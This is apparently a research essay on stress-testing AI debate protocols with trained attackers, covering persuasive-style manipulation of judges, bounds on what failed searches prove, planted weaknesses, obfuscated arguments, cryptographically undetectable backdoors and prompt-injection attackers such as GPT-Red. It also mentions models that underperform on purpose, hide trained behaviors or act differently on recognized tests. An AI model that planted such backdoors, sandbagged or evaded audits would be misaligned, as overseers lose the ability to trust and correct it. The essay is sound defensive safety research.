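The 90 judge failures could come from persuasive style or from misleading content. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used a method that could separate the two. They had language models debate which of two suspects committed the crime in a detective story with a known solution. A content plan set out each side's arguments and evidence, and a style plan set out how to express them. To test a manipulative style, they rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

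In a study of 369 people, the manipulations shifted verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The four styles had estimated effects between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the manipulation swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical change of style would probably have a smaller effect.

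The separation was also incomplete. The verbose version added a supporting reason, and the version designed to anchor readers on early information moved some of the content. Another version used logical fallacies, which arguably changed the argument itself.

For the debate test, the developer would rewrite each of the 90 lies in plain language, keeping its claims and evidence, and ask the judge again. If 60 now lose, style was probably the main reason those 60 had won. The other 30 contain claims the judge can't evaluate or errors it shares. Giving true answers the same persuasive style would show whether the style helps any answer or only false ones. The speaking order should stay fixed because Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

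### Questions nobody can check

On questions without an answer key, the developer can't apply the lie-only reward or separate true wins from false ones. Developers usually test instead on questions whose answers they know but the judge can't check. Chen and colleagues did this by showing a long passage to the debaters and hiding it from the judge. But a judge who lacks information may make different mistakes from one who lacks ability, as the judge of a superhuman debater would.

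Results may also fail to carry over if the debaters treat the two kinds of question differently. In Brown and colleagues' second experiment, an instruction to underperform on health questions kept improvements on other topics from carrying over to health questions. A critic that recognizes checkable questions as likely tests could similarly take more care on them than on other questions.

Some lies are detectable without an answer key. Take a question with exactly two possible answers, yes and no, one of which must be false. Train one attacker to defend each answer against the frozen critic. If the attacker for yes wins 70% of its debates and the attacker for no wins 60%, then the false answer wins at least 60% of the time, whichever it is. Across many questions,

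win rate of false answers ≥ average of the smaller of the two win rates

This is only a lower bound, and it can miss the worst failures. If the false answer always wins, the smaller win rate is zero. The method also doesn't show whether the critic or the judge was responsible for a failure. But it requires no knowledge of the truth, and it rewards each attacker simply for winning. Liu and colleagues' style comparison also requires no knowledge of the truth, since a verdict that changes with the wording is unreliable whichever answer is correct.

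A third approach is to examine the judge's internal activations. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, the Hacker, against a frozen reward model, which scores responses much as a debate judge does. They also trained a classifier, the Auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's activations. The Hacker earned reward for high scores and lost reward when the Auditor detected an exploit, so it had to keep finding less obvious ones.

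The Auditor needed examples of exploits to learn from, and not every high-scoring response from the Hacker was one. Beigi and colleagues ranked the Hacker's responses by

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the response's score exceeds that of a response people preferred. C measures whether, inside the reward model, the response and the preferred response differ in the same direction from a response people rejected. A response is suspicious if it gets a very high score for unusual reasons.

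They then compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits that the reward model had scored about as highly, with averages of 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, rated the genuine responses 0.78 and the exploits 0.34. The Auditor rated them 0.89 and 0.21.

A debate developer could train such a classifier on the judge's activations, using judge failures from questions with known answers, and then apply it to questions without known answers. It would work less well on unfamiliar tricks. An Auditor trained on flattery was fairly good at detecting padded responses, and vice versa, but Auditors did only slightly better than guessing when transferred to or from cheating on coding tests. The method also needs the judge's activations, so it can't help when the judge is a person.

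Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of responses, depending on the task and the type of response. If a debate classifier had a 7% error rate in both directions, it would correctly flag about 84 of the 90 judge failures among the attacker's 780 wins, but it would also wrongly flag about 48 of the other 690 wins.

The classifier would probably also overlook the 150 missed refutations. In those debates, the judge may have reasoned sensibly about the arguments it saw, and its activations would look normal. Adding more judges wouldn't necessarily help either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) proposes using several judges and notes that a diverse jury may reduce the systematic errors that let dishonest debaters win. But if the critic never mentions the flaw in an argument,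 each juror has to find it without help.

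## What a failed search does and does not prove

If an attacker reliably beats a frozen critic with lies, the critic or the judge has a weakness. One winning strategy is enough to show this, even if the attacker is otherwise as bad at debating as the attacker that beat KataGo was at Go. If the attacker fails, the critic or the judge may still have a weakness, because a test tries only a few of the possible opponents and another might win.

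A win still needs checking. Suppose the judge's random errors let even a hopeless lie win 5% of the time. An attacker that tells hopeless lies in 1,000 debates will win about 50 of them. If a winning lie then wins 18 of 20 replays, random errors can't explain it.

Nobody can check a failed search the way they can check a successful one. DeepMind's attacker couldn't beat a mediocre chess program, and local best response lost to a poker program that a perfect attacker would have beaten. Both results were accurate, but they reflected the attacker's weakness rather than the program's exploitability.

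### Three explanations for failure

An attacker may finish training without a winning lie for any of three reasons:

- No lie can reliably beat this critic in front of this judge.
- A winning lie exists, but the attacker never tried it.
- The attacker tried a winning lie, but the judge's rewards did not reinforce it.

The final win rate can look the same in all three cases, so the developer needs the training records to tell them apart. A script can list every false answer that won, and replaying those debates shows which of the answers win reliably. Any that do are exploits, even if the trained attacker never uses them. If none do, the attacker probably never tried a false answer that wins reliably, and the records can't show whether one exists.

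Training can fail to reinforce a winning lie because the lie is rare. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, a rare response becomes more common at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its probability. Suppose a lie wins 90% of debates and the attacker's other answers win 10%. In the model, an attacker that starts out telling the lie in 1 of 10,000 attempts needs about 500 times as many training steps to tell it half the time as an attacker that starts at 1 in 10. The first attacker could easily tell the lie a few times during a run without learning it.

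Judge errors add to the problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a mathematical study, finds that learning through debate is brittle when feedback is noisy, and that a slightly unreliable judge can reduce accuracy disproportionately. Even with a perfect judge, Brown and colleagues' critic was slow to unlearn its planted deference.

### Losing every debate

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug trial records no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, how many patients they included and how long they followed them. It also gives a formula for the largest side-effect rate consistent with seeing no cases.

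Applied to debate, the formula works as follows. If an attacker's true win rate is p, it loses n independent debates in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An attacker that loses all of 1,000 debates therefore has a win rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* points out that early studies may call for a different confidence level. For 99%, the limit is 4.6/n.

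This limit assumes that the debates are independent. If a developer runs 50 questions 20 times each, and the critic replies in much the same way each time a question is repeated, the 1,000 debates provide little more information about new questions than 50 would. The limit is then closer to 3/50, or 6%.

The limit also applies only to the attacker that played. Wang and colleagues' first Go attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version of KataGo, which puts its win rate below 0.3%, but their main attacker then beat the same program in almost every game.

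*Missing data as data* notes that a count of zero is stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly the whole population. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare there, but the same report from 10% is much less convincing. A developer might be able to test nearly every question in a narrow field, but no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of the arguments someone could make about those questions.

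Most attackers win some debates, so a null result usually means the attacker did no better than the proposer it replaced. With 1,000 debates for each and win rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 percentage points. A rare blind spot might raise the average win rate by only 0.3 points, and narrowing the margin to that size would take more than 200,000 debates for each. Running new debates on the questions where the attacker did best is more efficient.

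### Lies too rare to sample

If an attacker has a probability q of telling a particular lie in each debate, the chance that it never tells the lie in N debates is

(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−qN)

Brown and colleagues' self-play experiment had 256 training steps of 128 debates each, or 32,768 debates. Suppose an attacker with the same budget has a probability q of telling a particular lie in each debate. Its chance of never telling the lie is about 4% if q is 1 in 10,000, and about 97% if q is 1 in a million. A 95% chance of telling the lie at least once takes about 3/q debates, which is 3 million for the rarer lie.

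These figures assume that the lie works on every question. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, only about 14% of the debates concerned health. If a winning lie works only on health questions, and the attacker tells it in 1 of every 10,000 health debates, the attacker will miss it 63% of the time. The figures also assume that q stays the same. Training tends to concentrate on responses that already earn rewards, so a lie that starts out rare can become rarer.

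Researchers have tried to forecast rare behavior from smaller samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted response, and then extrapolates to the worst query in a larger set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a similar forecast. Let F be the share of queries for which the probability of a harmful response is no higher than some threshold. Then, for n new queries,

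chance that at least one exceeds the threshold = 1 − F^n

If F is 99.9%, for example, a set of 1,000 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one above the threshold.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tests the method on 7,725 queries, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Estimates from a random 30% of the queries reliably forecast results for the rest. This was probably an easy test, because a random split is likely to put paraphrases of the same request in both groups.

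A debate developer could use the same method to forecast winning lies. The forecast would cover lies an attacker might find by chance over many more debates, but not lies it might learn through more training. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also assumes that future queries resemble past ones, and it tests forecasts only for query sets up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set. The paper presents training or searching for rare behavior as an alternative with different assumptions, and suggests weighing the two sets against each other.

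### Calibration with planted weaknesses

A failed search is more informative if the developer knows how often the attacker finds weaknesses that exist. To measure this, the developer can plant weaknesses in several copies of the critic, attack each copy with the same method and budget, and record the share s that the attacker finds.

Let π be the probability, before the test, that the real critic has a weakness. If the attacker finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

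probability of a weakness = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + 1 − π]

Suppose 50 of 100 critics have a weakness, and the attacker finds it in 80% of them. The attacker will expose 40 flawed critics, and the other 10 will pass, as will the 50 sound ones. A critic that passes therefore has a 10 in 60 chance of being flawed, or about 0.17. If the attacker finds only 30% of weaknesses, 35 flawed critics will pass, and the chance rises to 35 in 85, or about 0.41.

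| Share of planted weaknesses found | Probability after a null result, starting from 0.1 | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The starting probability matters a great deal, and the Go experiments are a reason to set it high. Every defended program lost most of its games to Tseng and colleagues' retrained attackers in at least one setting.

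The detection rate is also uncertain. If an attacker finds 8 of 10 planted weaknesses, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%. If the starting probability of a weakness is 0.5, the probability after a null result could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.34.

Using several attackers helps if they miss different things. Three independent attackers that each find 80% of weaknesses would together miss fewer than 1%, so if all three failed, a starting probability of 0.5 that the debater has a weakness would fall to about 0.01. But if a quarter of natural weaknesses are of a kind none of the attackers can find, the probability can't fall below 0.2, however many times they try.

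All of this depends on planted weaknesses being about as hard to find as natural ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the planting method can matter. The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behavior from sample conversations, and others from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

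Averaged across its tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% with the hardest, although the 14 behaviors were the same. After a null result, a starting probability of 0.5 that a behavior was present would fall to 0.33 with the first rate and 0.44 with the second. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviors in the easiest models, but in the hardest models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had calibrated the best tool only on the easiest models would have been far too confident in it on the hardest ones.

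The investigator asked questions instead of training an attacker, so these rates don't carry over to debate, though the difficulty probably does. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which may make planted behaviors easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), for example, models learned a false fact from synthetic documents, and asking them whether they had any surprising beliefs often revealed it, because of quirks in those documents.

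Brown and colleagues' critic deferred on health questions in general, so an attacker could have found the weakness by telling almost any lie about health. A gap left by self-play might be narrower, involving only one kind of argument. To imitate such a gap, a developer could keep one kind of lie out of a critic's self-play and see whether an attacker finds the weakness. Planting weaknesses in several ways would give a range of detection rates, and the lowest would be the safest to rely on.

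### Flaws that neither debater can locate

Some false arguments would survive even a very thorough search for flaws. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. To ensure that the problems would be hard for the judges, they had to pass a critical reasoning test but get at least one easy physics question wrong. The experiments showed that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

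An example from logic shows how this is possible. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, claim 1 is wrong. If A is true, claim 2 is wrong, because F is false. Exactly one claim is wrong, but a critic that doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can then defend each claim with two more, built in the same way. After k rounds there are 2^k claims, and only one is wrong. When k is 10, a critic that picks a claim at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error.

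The critic can truthfully object that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest critic can make the same objection to a long, correct argument, and the judge may be unable to tell the two situations apart.

Retraining the critic against a frozen proposer may never expose an obfuscated argument, because finding the error would take more computation than the critic has. An attack by a new proposer can still reveal the problem on questions with an answer key, because the developer can see that the winning answer is false without finding the error in the argument. Without an answer key, the false answer would look well defended.

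Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when a critic could find a flaw by looking in random places. This is possible if the argument is short, or if it is robust enough that the conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in their physics arguments, so it is unclear how often such errors cannot be found.

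The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires the proposer's argument to be robust. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and loses if the critic shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there.

For example, suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and the proposer says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half of the papers support it, so the proposer must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. A critic that checks one paper at random from the two thirds has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. If the proposer had instead said that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and the critic could object that the argument is too fragile.

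These rules limit how often a search can miss a false answer. If the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each of d steps, each debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, that minimum is 1 in 16, so a false answer survives 48 independent debates at most 4.5% of the time.

This detection rate comes from a proof, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it with planted weaknesses. The proof assumes that the critic follows the sampling rule and that human judgments of the final subclaims are correct. Fragile arguments can still take many human judgments to check. The paper proves that if a protocol can only ask for these judgments, without using any knowledge of how people reach them, the number it needs grows at least in proportion to ρ^d.

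### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Someone who controls how a model is built can also hide a weakness on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to do this with a digital signature scheme. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one. The saboteur adds a signature check to a finished model, which then works as follows:

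1. Treat one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature.
2. If the signature is valid, give whatever output the message specifies.
3. Otherwise, give the original model's output.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that if secure signature schemes exist, a saboteur can add a backdoor to the model produced by any training procedure. No efficient tester can then tell the backdoored model from the original by querying them, except with negligible probability. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, which sets how hard the signatures are to forge. Cryptographers widely believe that secure schemes exist, but nobody has proved it.

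A saboteur could plant a backdoor that makes a critic concede whenever the proposer's text contains a valid signature. A proposer with the secret key could then win with any answer, provided the judge respects the concession. An attacker without the key would almost certainly never produce a valid signature, and training wouldn't help, because a nearly correct signature earns no more reward than random text. The search would give the same result with or without the backdoor, so a failed search shouldn't change the developer's estimate of this risk.

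The critic's true exploitability could still be close to the maximum. A proposer network with the secret key built in could be quite small and would be close to a best response. The definition of exploitability includes this network, but no feasible search would find it.

The theorem doesn't show that ordinary debate training produces such weaknesses. A gap that self-play leaves by accident has no secret key protecting it, and an attacker may well find it. The theorem covers models that output a category or a number, which fits a critic that only agrees or disagrees. The same signature check could presumably control a model that writes full critiques, but Goldwasser and colleagues didn't prove this.

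Examining the weights may also reveal the signature check, though finding an input that triggers it would still be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who can see all the weights, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer of random features, not for language models.

Further training might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any network can be rebuilt as three identical copies that vote on the output. A small change to any single weight then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. Having another model rewrite the proposer's text before the critic reads it would probably break a signature that triggers the backdoor, unless the saboteur had prepared for this.

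Tampering with training data is not enough to plant a backdoor with this kind of protection. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model a rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, the backdoored models learned a learnable secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was too hard to learn, both accuracies stayed near 50%.

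This doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed, because Kaneko's defenders started with examples of triggers, and a debate attacker has to discover them. Kaneko also tested a defender that found its own examples by searching the backdoored model. Each trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. The search worked well for one or two strings and needed more data for three to eight. With ten, the defender usually failed to reach the target accuracy within 10,000 examples. A backdoor can therefore be hard to find even if it doesn't use cryptography.

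### How much weight a failed search can bear

Repeated failures by strong attackers are still useful evidence. If an attacker finds 80% of realistic planted weaknesses but nothing in the real critic, the probability that the critic has a weakness might fall from 0.5 to 0.17, which could reasonably affect a decision. If a developer is choosing between two critics and the same attackers beat only one, the other is the better choice, even though it may have an undiscovered flaw. Such evidence may be enough when individual mistakes do little harm and the developer can correct them later.

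A failed search is much weaker evidence when it is the only support for a claim of safety. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the general point that defenses that passed weak tests have often failed against attacks adapted to them.

Calibration also becomes impractical when the standard is high. For a failed search to lower the probability of a weakness from 0.5 to 1 in 1,000, the attacker would have to be able to find about 99.9% of weaknesses. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require the attacker to find every one of about 3,000 planted weaknesses. Even then, whether the result applied to natural weaknesses would depend on how closely the planted ones resembled them, and it would be no evidence against a cryptographic backdoor.

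Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the debate argument with others, such as tests that tempt the model to misbehave and evidence from inside the network. They think independent arguments could add up to a decent safety case even if each has flaws. For example, if there is a 0.17 chance of a weakness after a failed attack, and an unrelated check that catches 80% of weaknesses also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.04. It falls that far only if the two checks don't fail for the same reason, and a model that recognizes tests and holds back could pass both.

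## The compute a best-response test needs

How strong the evidence from a failed search is depends partly on how much compute the search used. The game experiments give some idea of how much is involved, and a simple calculation gives a rough figure for language-model debaters.

### What attackers cost in games

Local best response is cheap because it involves no training. For each bet it considers, it queries the frozen program's strategy for every hand the program might hold. With n bet sizes and 1,326 possible hands, Lisý and Bowling calculate that a test takes at most

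1,326n + 1

times as much computation as ordinary play. For 56 bet sizes, that is about 74,000 times. If the program works out its strategy for all hands at once, the multiplier drops to about 57.

A learned attacker has to play very many games. For each experiment in the 2022 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues used about 128 TPUs (Google's AI chips) to play games and four more to train the network. The attacker trained for 100,000 steps, an eighth as many as the AlphaZero setup it was based on.

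The attacks on KataGo are the best documented. The table gives the compute figures from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* in days of running one V100, an older Nvidia chip.

| Attack | V100 days | Share of KataGo's training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing exploit | 20.4 | 0.13% | 99.9%, KataGo without search |
| Captured ring | 2,223.2 | 14% | 97.3%, KataGo at 4,096 visits |
| Captured ring, resumed against a later network | 1,154.9 more | – | 47%, KataGo at 4,096 visits |

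The ring attack took 109 times as much compute as the passing exploit. A developer who had capped the test at 1% of KataGo's training compute would have found the passing exploit, patched it, and probably missed the ring attack. Each extra point of win rate also took more compute against the later network, which had trained on ring positions. The paper suggests that much more training of this kind might make the compute needed to exploit KataGo impractically large.

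Using the attack is far cheaper than finding it, since the trained attacker needed only 600 visits per move.

### A cost model for debaters

A language model performs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) uses this rule to measure the compute used by attacks on chatbots. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and takes about 4 more operations per parameter, so training on a token takes about 6 operations per parameter in total.

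Let A, D and J be the number of parameters in the attacker, the frozen debater and the judge. Let a, d and j be the number of tokens each one processes, and k the number of votes. Then

operations per debate = 2Aa + 2Dd + 2Jjk + 6Aa

The last term is the attacker's update. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

In an example debate, two debaters, each with 3 billion active parameters, process 1,500 tokens each, and an 8-billion-parameter judge reads a 2,000-token transcript eight times, once per vote.

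| Part of the debate | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's text | 9 × 10^12 | 3% |
| Frozen debater's text | 9 × 10^12 | 3% |
| Judge's reading | 2.56 × 10^14 | 85% |
| Attacker's update | 2.7 × 10^13 | 9% |
| Total | 3.01 × 10^14 | 100% |

A run the size of Brown and colleagues' self-play experiment, with 256 steps of 128 debates each (32,768 debates in total), takes about 10^19 operations. A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish in about seven hours. A real run would take longer because chips are inefficient at generating text one token at a time.

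The example also assumes that the judge votes without writing anything. If it wrote a 3,000-word evaluation (roughly 4,000 tokens) before each of the eight votes, the evaluations would take another 5.1 × 10^14 operations per debate, more than everything in the table combined.

A full test also requires training five attackers under each of two reward rules, which takes ten runs against the real critic. Repeating this against ten critics with planted weaknesses, to calibrate the test, takes another 100 runs and brings the total to about 10^21 operations. Calibration uses more than 90% of that compute, so a developer short of compute will be tempted to skip it, but a search that finds no exploit is hard to interpret without it.

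### Human judges

With human judges, the main cost is paying them to read. A 2,000-token transcript is about 1,500 words, which takes around six minutes to read. One human verdict on each of the 32,768 debates would take about 3,300 hours, or $49,000 at $15 an hour. Eight verdicts per debate would take 26,000 hours and cost about $390,000. By comparison, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports 507 human decisions across five experiments, and more than 75,000 by language models.

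Extra human votes may also add little accuracy. In that study, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, and majority votes were right 62.5% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate didn't help.

It would take less human time to train the attacker against a model judge and have people judge only the final debates. One verdict on each of 1,000 debates would take about 100 hours. But the attacker would learn what persuades the model, which may not be what persuades people. In the same study, reading debates raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. If people reject the attacker's lies, that may only be because the attacker learned to exploit the model's weaknesses instead of theirs.

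### Ways to lower the cost

The easiest way to reduce compute is to have the judge process the transcript once and reuse the stored intermediate results for all eight votes. This cuts the example's total from 9.9 × 10^18 operations to 2.5 × 10^18, and the judge's share from 85% to 42%. It takes extra memory but shouldn't affect the verdicts. It doesn't reduce the compute needed for reasoning that the judge writes separately for each vote.

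Another option is to train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the attacker, and leave its original weights fixed. Training then takes about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, which saves only 3% of the original total. The larger benefit is lower memory use, because the attacker and the frozen debater can share one copy of the original weights. But an adapter may limit how far the attacker can move from its starting behavior, and an attacker that shares the debater's weights starts with any gaps the debater has.

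Best-of-N sampling requires no training. Suppose the developer in the example samples 50 lies on each of 100 questions, gets one critique of each lie, and has the judge read each debate once. This takes about 2.5 × 10^17 operations, or 2.5% of what a training run takes. Sampling can find only lies that the starting model already tells with some frequency, so it works better as a first pass than as a replacement for training.

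Longer debates quickly become more expensive to sample, as Arcadia Alignment's experiments show. For each question, its researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 calls to the debaters and cost around $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Judging cost about $3 because a smaller open model gave each verdict as a single token. Without rebuttals, each question would need 2,550 calls to the debaters, which would cost about $24 at the same price per call.

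The rebuttals improved the proposer's accuracy on coding problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. The judge hacking on the coding problems appeared with selection among at most 20 solutions, so a first pass that only selects among solutions can find some weaknesses before any training.

Attackers can also use their samples better by learning from each attempt. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, texts that trick an AI system into disobeying its proper instructions. Before training it, they gave an ordinary model a tool for testing attacks on the target and revising them. For the same number of queries, this method succeeded more often than independent best-of-N attempts, especially when there were many queries. However, the comparison counts queries rather than operations, and an attacker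 that rereads its earlier attempts processes more tokens each time.

In debate, such an attacker could test a lie on the frozen critic, read the critique and rewrite the weak step. The developer would then have to replay the finished lie in new debates, since one success after many tries may be luck. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that sampling more responses from the target often elicited more harmful answers with less computation than further optimizing the attack. The same caution applies to this finding, because a jailbreaker may need only one harmful answer, while exploitability depends on the average result. A critic that misses a lie once in 50 debates is only slightly exploitable by that lie.

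One attacker can train against several frozen critics at once. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen models, and it learned attacks specific to each. A developer could likewise spread the compute for one attacker over several checkpoints or planted critics, but the attacker would get less practice against each.

### How large the budget should be

Training an attacker takes almost as much compute per debate as self-play. In the example, the attack takes 3.01 × 10^14 operations per debate, while self-play takes 3.28 × 10^14 because it updates two debaters instead of one. Training an attacker on as many debates as the original debaters played therefore nearly doubles the total training compute.

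The share of training compute used in Go is a poor guide to how long an attack on debaters should run. The absolute number of debates probably matters more. KataGo's training took more than 15,000 V100 days, so 14% of it was still a very long run. For debaters trained for 256 steps, 14% of the compute would cover only about 39 steps of attack. Brown and colleagues' critic was still learning to catch lies after 6,380 steps, about 25 times as many as those debaters were trained for.

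If debate training is going to continue, a reasonable minimum is to let the attacker play as many debates as the developer still plans to run. Otherwise, the debater will have more chances to find a winning lie in later training than the attacker had in the test. Even that many debates may not be enough, because one attacker may miss a winning lie that another would find.

With a very large compute budget, the attacker may win just by becoming a better debater. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* tracked training compute partly to rule out "attacks" that consisted of training a stronger Go program. This concern matters less for an attacker rewarded only for winning with false answers, because such a win is a problem however skilled the attacker is.

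GPT-Red shows how much compute a leading lab has been willing to use to train an attacker. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production GPT-5 models. They call it the largest published safety training run of its kind. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's post announcing the model, likewise compares the compute to that of some of the company's largest post-training runs, without giving a figure in operations or dollars. The post reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

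GPT-Red learned by self-play against many defenders that were also training, so it was not a best response to one frozen model. Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker. Those attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on, which is fine for a best-response test because it concerns only one defender. They were also more likely to settle on one style of attack. This is a reason to divide the budget among several runs, since a single attacker may keep using the first weakness it finds.

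A best-response test also needs this compute again each time the defender is retrained. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in a replica of a public prompt-injection contest then fell below 4%. But GPT-Red had finished its own training before this, like the old Go attackers that failed against defended versions of KataGo. It could still revise its attacks by querying GPT-5.6, which makes this a stronger test than replaying old attacks, but a best-response test would have required training the attacker again.

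### Success against compute

Suppose we train one attacker against each of two critics, using 10^19 operations per attacker, and both end up winning with lies 20% of the time. The win rate against the first critic reached 20% early and stayed there, while the win rate against the second stayed near 2% for most of the run and was climbing steeply at the end. Further training would probably raise the win rate more against the second critic. A plot of win rate against cumulative compute would show the difference between the two runs.

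Ehghaghi and colleagues plot such curves for attacks on chatbots, and also report the least compute at which an attack succeeds on half of the harmful requests. For one 8-billion-parameter model, they compared stock disguises, such as role-play, with an attack in which a second model rewrites the request after each refusal. Which attack looked stronger depended on the compute budget. Within ten attempts, rewriting succeeded on 75% of requests and the disguises on 67%, but the disguises reached 50% with about 41 trillion operations, while rewriting needed 80 trillion.

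Their results also show why one attacker's curve can't be substituted for another's. Against a safety-trained version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rewriting attack succeeded 75% of the time, down from 98% against the original, while an attack that used the model's gradients succeeded 67% of the time, up from 36%. The compute an attack needed also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm within a single model. For debate, this suggests plotting each attacker and each broad subject separately, because a critic might fail on health questions at much lower attack compute than on physics questions.

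Ehghaghi and colleagues count a request as broken after one success in up to ten attempts, so their curves can only rise. A debate curve should instead show the average win rate of lies in new debates on held-out questions, which can fall. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* notes that further optimization sometimes made attacks less effective. Developers should therefore save attackers throughout training, since the last one may not be the best. They should also count the compute spent on failed runs. If one run in five finds a winning lie and each run takes 10^19 operations, finding one takes about 5 × 10^19 operations on average.

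Even a curve that has flattened may reflect the attacker's limits. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 try to steal data from a coding agent in ten test scenarios, and plotted successful attacks against the tokens each attacker had used. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easy scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red broke harder ones. Someone who had seen only GPT-5.5's curve might have concluded that the agent had few weaknesses left.
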